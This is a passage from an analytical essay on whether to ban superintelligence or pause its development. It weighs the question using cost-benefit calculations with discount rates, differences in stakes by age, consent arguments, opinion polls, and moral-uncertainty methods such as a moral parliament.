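| None | $3.6 million | $340 million |
| 3% | $1.6 million | $7.9 million |
| 7% | $0.9 million | $3.4 million |

Raising the discount rate from zero to 7% removes about three quarters of the value of the extra income and 99% of the value of the extra years, because the income starts immediately while most of those years are centuries away.

If *V* is the value of a life under the ban and *F* is what success would add, the ban passes when *pV* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. This is the break-even formula with money in place of years. At a 1% risk and a 3% discount rate, the ban passes only if superintelligence would add less than about $5,600 a year, or 6%, to the average income. At a 10% risk, the limit is $61,000 a year.

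The assumption that incomes would double may be too optimistic or far too modest. Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a talk to business executives, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and computers arrived. Those inventions may only have kept growth from slowing, and AI might do the same. Jones also thinks that AI could raise growth substantially by automating research, but that a few tasks that are hard to automate may hold everything else back. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If the extra $90,000 arrived 20 years after a launch, it would be worth a third as much to people alive today as if it arrived at launch, at a 3% discount rate.

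### Cases in which the answer flips

The first row of the next table assumes a 10% risk that everyone dies, doubled incomes, no change in lifespans and a 3% discount rate. Each later row changes the assumptions listed in it. All figures are in millions of dollars per current US resident.

| Case | Gain from the ban | Loss from the ban | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.00 | 1.47 | −0.47 |
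| 7% discount rate | 1.00 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 20% risk | 2.00 | 1.31 | +0.69 |
| Extra income matters less to richer people | 1.00 | 0.94 | +0.06 |
| Tool AI provides half the extra income under the ban | 1.08 | 0.74 | +0.35 |
| 7% discount rate, counting future residents' income | 1.00 | 1.16 | −0.16 |
| 20% risk, and success stops ageing | 2.00 | 8.67 | −6.67 |

The ban fails at the lower of the two official American discount rates and passes at the higher, so an agency that followed the 2003 circular exactly would report both results. A higher discount rate also favours the ban over building now in the presentist calculation.

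The fourth row applies a weighting that Freeman and Groom recommend, in which an extra pound is worth 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income. This reduces the value of doubling a person's income to 64% of its face value, and the ban then narrowly passes.

A ban is harder to justify under the British government's rules, because Britain values a year of healthy life less, relative to income, than the United States does. In 2020–21 prices, British GDP per person was about £35,000, so a £70,000 QALY is worth two years of it, compared with about six in the American figures. If superintelligence doubled British incomes and changed nothing else, the break-even risk would be 35/(70 + 35), or 33%, compared with 14% in the United States. Britain has traditionally discounted health at only 1.5%, which would lower the break-even risk there to about 27%.

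Cost-benefit analysts are also supposed to consider realistic alternatives, such as a pause. Suppose the 10% risk falls by a tenth each year. At a 7% discount rate, a ban is better than building now, but a ten-year pause is better than the ban by about $220,000 per person. At a 3% rate, the pause is better by $710,000.

### Where the method breaks down

The value of a statistical life comes from people's choices about very small risks. A worker who accepts an extra $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $5 million for a 50% chance, even though the calculation makes the two bargains equivalent. The calculation is reasonable for a risk of 1 in 1,000, doubtful at 1%, and provides almost no evidence at 10% or more.

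Another problem is that people can't pay more than they have. At a 3% discount rate, the average American's lifetime income is worth about $1.6 million. At $10 million a life, paying to remove a 16% risk would use up all of it, so hardly anyone could pay $5 million to remove a 50% risk.

An analyst could instead ask how much people would have to receive before they accepted the risk. Their wealth doesn't limit that amount, and many people would refuse a 10% risk of death at any price. Which question is appropriate depends on whether people already have a right not to face the danger or developers have a right to build, and the rules for pricing a life don't settle this. If people have a right not to face the danger, developers would have to compensate them, and a ban would easily pass the cost-benefit test. If developers have a right to build, the public would have to pay them to stop.

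The discount rate also stops making sense if the policy changes how fast the economy grows. Freeman and Groom estimate the risk-free part of their rate partly from the formula

*r* = *δ* + *μg* + *R*,

where *δ* is now pure time preference, *μ* measures how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer, *g* is economic growth and *R* allows for rare disasters. Their values give 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5%, or about 1.9%. They round this to 2% after comparing it with other evidence, and then add 1% for the risk of an ordinary project. If superintelligence raised growth to 10% a year, the formula would give 12.5%. An official who assumed 10% growth for ever and kept the 3% rate would get an infinite value for the extra income.

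They propose a lower rate, 1.5%, for projects that work like insurance and pay off when society is in trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. A ban is partly like these projects, but the benefits it gives up would arrive in a much richer world, and by the same reasoning officials should discount those benefits more heavily. Using one rate for both sides of the calculation therefore probably makes a ban look worse than it should.

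Freeman and Groom themselves do not think a standard rate suits decisions like this one. For projects that could transform the economy, or whose effects last more than 125 years, they want the government to set out the effects on people's welfare explicitly. Jones partly does this by using a utility function, but the verdict then depends heavily on the function's curvature. Freeman and Groom also say that methods that put a value on keeping options open are better for handling irreversible outcomes such as extinction.

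The analysis only partly counts unborn people. Officials normally count the income of whoever will be living in the country in 2090, discounted to the present, so Ines's lower income under a ban is a cost. But they count deaths only among people who would otherwise be alive, so if superintelligence kills everyone before she is conceived, they don't count the loss of the life she would have had. Including future residents' income raises the American break-even risk from 14% to 23% at a 3% discount rate. If officials also counted the lives those people would have had, it would return to 14%. As a partial remedy, Shulman and Thornley suggest adding whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations, which would give unborn people as much weight as voters choose.

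### Closer to the presentist verdict

A government following these rules ends up much closer to presentism than to longtermism. If superintelligence stopped ageing and changed nothing else, the American calculation would give a break-even risk of 44% at a 3% discount rate and 26% at a 7% rate. The 44% matches what the presentist got by counting discounted years, because the price of a life cancels out.

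The resemblance is strongest on whether a restriction should be permanent. In the starting case with a falling risk, replacing a 100-year pause with a permanent ban costs each current resident about $6,700 at a 3% discount rate and $70 at 7%. Even these sums depend on the model's unrealistic number of centenarians. A longtermist who thinks a ban would preserve only 1% of the future's value would consider the same change one of the worst decisions a government could make.

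Shulman and Thornley are probably right that longtermists and ordinary officials can agree on a lot of spending to prevent catastrophes. That agreement does not extend to a permanent ban, because the largest possible loss from a ban lies centuries past the point where official discount rates reduce almost everything to zero.

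## Deciding when people and moral views disagree

Most of the calculations so far average over everyone alive or everyone in one country. But people differ greatly in how much they could gain or lose from superintelligence.

### Who gains from an early launch

Someone who will probably die soon anyway gives up little by gambling on superintelligence. This table compares, for people of different ages, building it now with banning it permanently. It uses a 3% discount rate and the earlier rule that an adult's yearly risk of death doubles every eight years.

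| Person | Years left under a ban | Discounted years | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, life no better after a success | 45 | 24.0 | 26% |
| Aged 30, life twice as good after a success | 45 | 24.0 | 63% |
| Aged 60, life no better after a success | 19 | 13.9 | 57% |
| Aged 80, life no better after a success | 7.5 | 6.4 | 80% |

The first row could describe a 30-year-old whose life is very comfortable, and the second a 30-year-old in poverty. Rosa has Alzheimer's disease, which leaves her with fewer and worse years ahead than the third row assumes, so her break-even risk is higher than 57%. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than people who are satisfied and secure.

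Without discounting, all of them would accept a risk above 96% if the only alternative were a permanent ban, but they would still disagree about how long to wait for safer AI. In the earlier example, 60-year-olds would plan to wait 8 years and 30-year-olds would plan to wait 22.

Whether a long pause ever ends also matters less to older people, even though they have the most to gain from an early launch. Suppose a 30-year pause would cut the risk from 50% to 2%. If the pause became permanent, the average 30-year-old would lose 6.3 discounted years, but the average 60-year-old would lose only 1.7, because most 60-year-olds would die within the 30 years anyway.

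### Priority to the worse off

Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds, and life would be no better after a success. If everyone counts equally, the break-even risk at a 3% discount rate is 42%. If each 60-year-old counts double because they have fewer years left, the break-even risk rises to 47%.

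Bostrom expects the same kind of weighting to shorten the best wait, though he does not calculate by how much. The worse off have less to lose from a failed launch, and those who are old or ill cannot wait for better odds. He finds that poor people also have fewer years left on average than rich people, because the younger populations of poor countries only partly make up for their lower life expectancy.

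The result depends on whether being badly off means having few years left, which favours the old, or having lived few years so far, which favours the young. Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just for having lived less so far.

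He thinks comparing whole lifespans is more plausible. If medicine keeps improving at its recent pace, people in rich countries who are now about 80 will have the shortest total lives, because younger people will benefit from decades of progress and the very oldest have already outlived most of their generation. Since far more people are under 80 than over it, this comparison also gives extra weight mainly to people who want an early launch.

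However, Bostrom compares how people would fare without superintelligence. If a failed launch killed a five-year-old, that child would have had a much shorter life than nearly anyone under a ban. An evaluator who gives priority to whoever actually ends up with the shortest life would give the most weight to deaths like this, and so would have a reason to wait longer before launching. Priority to the worse off therefore supports an early launch less clearly than Bostrom suggests.

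### Is seventy years enough?

Some people think that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but that living far beyond that age adds little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, because it treats a life like a cup that can hold only so much.

Counting years after 70 for nothing changes the calculation dramatically. A 30-year-old under a ban can expect about 36.6 more years before turning 70. After a successful launch they could expect 39.4, since hardly anyone would die young. If life is no better after a success, the break-even risk is 7%, even without discounting. If life is twice as good, it is 54%. The view also shifts priority to the young, who have not yet had their 70 years and could lose them in a failed launch.

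Someone who holds this view has one of the best presentist arguments for a permanent ban. Better clinics, safer roads and tool AI could prevent many of the remaining early deaths. If life were no better after a success, preventing those deaths would bring the break-even risk even closer to zero.

Bostrom replies that people confuse being old with the things that now come with it, such as pain, loneliness and loss of independence. If superintelligence restored people's health and their friends were still alive, there would be no reason for their years to lose value after 70. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which people making decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up some of their remaining time for better health.

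This reply is convincing against the claim that later years are worthless, but weaker against the more modest claim that everyone should have a chance at 70 years before anyone gets 1,400. A person can value their own eightieth year highly and still think it would be unfair to risk a child's tenth year for it.

### Does anyone need permission?

Haggstrom objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". He imagines asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of early launch could say that people are confused about what they really want, but Haggstrom considers gambling with their lives on that basis unacceptably paternalistic. He therefore wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. His 2025 paper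 *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* had already argued for informed consent.

A majority vote imposes its result on people who would have chosen differently, so it isn't consent in the medical sense. A patient can refuse surgery while the person in the next bed accepts it, but nobody can opt out of a launch that might kill everyone. Rosa can't opt out of a ban either.

It is less clear whether a ban needs consent. People do not usually need permission to avoid doing something dangerous, and governments keep unproven drugs off the market without asking every dying patient. But drug regulators reconsider when better evidence arrives. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be like refusing a drug even after researchers had proved it safe, and people dying for lack of it could reasonably ask who had agreed to that. The case for requiring consent is much stronger for a permanent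 ban than for a pause.

The Future of Life Institute's statement is one-sided because it calls for strong public buy-in before anyone lifts the prohibition but not before governments impose it. If building superintelligence and banning it for good each required a two-thirds majority, probably neither would get one. Governments would then need a default policy, and a restriction that people could still vote to lift or extend would leave both options open.

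### What surveys have asked

Several pollsters have asked about banning or delaying superintelligence, mostly in the United States. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the Future of Life Institute's own survey, by Bryson Gillette. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) tested a ban against two alternatives. Common Dreams reported a Data for Progress poll on a bill in Congress, and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* summarised a YouGov poll of Britons.

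| Pollster | Sample | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | 30% |
| | | Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 34% |
| YouGov | 2,344 British adults | Ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
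| | | Temporary ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% to 66% |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Permanent ban on superintelligence and temporary pause on other advanced AI | 68% to 25% |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that 63% supported a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% did when the alternative was safety standards. Even the 63% were choosing a pause, because the question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) described a ban "for the time being" on anything more powerful than existing systems, until research has proved that such systems would be safe. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

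The 68% in the last row is weak evidence of a mandate for a permanent ban. Common Dreams reports a single figure for the two measures together, so some respondents may have wanted only the pause. The bill is also unusually broad. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that only matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. They call the ban permanent, but a later Congress could repeal it.

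The best evidence of support for a permanent ban is that 30% of respondents told Bryson Gillette that developers should never build superhuman AI, when they could have chosen to allow it after proof of safety. But 58% of the whole sample thought that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it. At least 22% must therefore have liked that reason and still opposed development under current conditions. The survey asked about the benefits and the policy separately, so its results cannot show how many people would give up a cure for ageing to keep a ban.

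None of these surveys covered what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life, or how long a pause should last. This gap is more frustrating because older people, who should be keenest on an early launch in Bostrom's model, are more worried about AI than younger people. According to the AI Policy Institute, 73% of voters aged 65 and over are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. In the Bryson Gillette survey, opponents of superhuman AI were also older than average. Older people may doubt that superintelligence would make them young again, worry about their grandchildren or feel that they have had a full life, and each explanation has a different implication for policy.

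The samples come from two countries with about 5% of the world's population, so they cannot show whether a solid majority of humanity would agree to anything.

### Weighing moral views by their stakes

People who agree on the risks can still hold different moral views, and one person may be unsure which view is right. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend treating this uncertainty much like any other. Under their approach, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, we estimate how good each option is on each view, multiply by the probability that the view is correct, add up the results for each option and choose the option with the highest total.

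Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 50% probability to presentism with a 3% discount rate, 10% to longtermism and 40% to a strict consent view, on which nobody may expose others to a serious risk of death unless they all agree. As before, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. Under the conditional pause, developers go ahead after ten years, when the risk has fallen to 17%.

To compare the views in a common unit, the next table uses years of life per person now alive. For the longtermist, success leads to a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 125 million years for each person alive today. A ban preserves 1% of that, perhaps because humanity would not survive long without superintelligence. The strict consent view does not supply any numbers, so the table assumes that launching at a 50% risk is as wrong as taking 100 years from everyone, and that the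 wrong is proportional to the risk.

| View | Weight | Build now | Conditional pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | 50% | 16.3 | 23.2 | 18.2 |
| Strict consent | 40% | −100 | −34 | 0 |
| Longtermist | 10% | 62.5 million | 102.5 million | 1.25 million |
| Weighted average | | 6.25 million | 10.25 million | 125,000 |

The pause comes out best. The weighted average puts building now far ahead of the ban, even though the presentist and strict consent views, which together have 90% of the weight, both rank the ban higher. This is because the longtermist numbers are so large that the other two views have practically no influence. For the ban to rank above building now, the probability of longtermism would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million, or below 1 in 10⁴² if the calculation used Bostrom's 10⁵² simulated lives instead of a future on Earth.

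This does not always count against a ban. If the longtermist thought a ban would preserve 99% of the value of success, the ban would score about 12.4 million and beat the pause. The decision would still depend almost entirely on *B*, the share of that value a ban preserves, rather than on what the other views imply.

A defender can say that this is correct, because the stakes are that high if longtermism is true. But by the same reasoning, any view could determine the choice if the stakes it assigned were high enough. If a view held that exposing people to this risk is infinitely wrong, everyone who gave that view any weight would have to choose the permanent ban.

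One way to prevent this is to put every view on the same scale, with its best option at 1 and its worst at 0.

| View | Weight | Build now | Conditional pause | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentist | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Strict consent | 40% | 0 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Longtermist | 10% | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The pause is still best, but the ban now comes second. The drawback is that this scaling ignores real differences in stakes. If two views have equal weight, one on which the choice hardly matters has as much influence as one on which everything depends on it.

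### A moral parliament

Bostrom suggested another approach in 2009, which Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). We imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates debate, make deals and vote. A view doesn't get more seats for implying that more is at stake, but its delegates can give way on matters they care less about in return for support on those they care about most.

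With the same weights, there are 50 presentists, 40 strict consent delegates and 10 longtermists. The pause beats building now by 100 votes to 0 and beats the permanent ban by 60 to 40. The ban beats building now by 90 to 10.

The delegates could probably improve on the ten-year pause. Waiting 20 years instead would reduce the risk at launch from 17% to 6%. The presentists would lose 0.9 discounted years per person, while for the longtermists the future's value would rise from 82% to 92% of the value of a safe launch today. The strict consent delegates would still object to the launch, but it would expose people to about a third as much risk. The presentists might accept the longer pause in return for a guarantee that it will end once the risk is low enough, which the longtermists would also want. So the parliament might well settle on a longer conditional pause with strong safeguards against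 it becoming permanent.

If the strict consent delegates had 60 seats, they could pass a permanent ban on their own. To protect minorities, Bostrom proposed that delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. The majority would then have a reason to make concessions, even though the option with the most votes would actually win. The longtermists would offer almost anything for a clause allowing later generations to lift the ban. But nobody knows exactly how imaginary delegates would bargain, so the parliament gives a less definite answer than a weighted average does.

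Longtermist beliefs about a ban still affect the parliament's decision, but they no longer determine it alone. If the ten longtermists came to believe a ban would preserve 99% of the future's value, they would join the strict consent delegates, and the vote between a permanent ban and a ten-year pause would be tied at 50 each.
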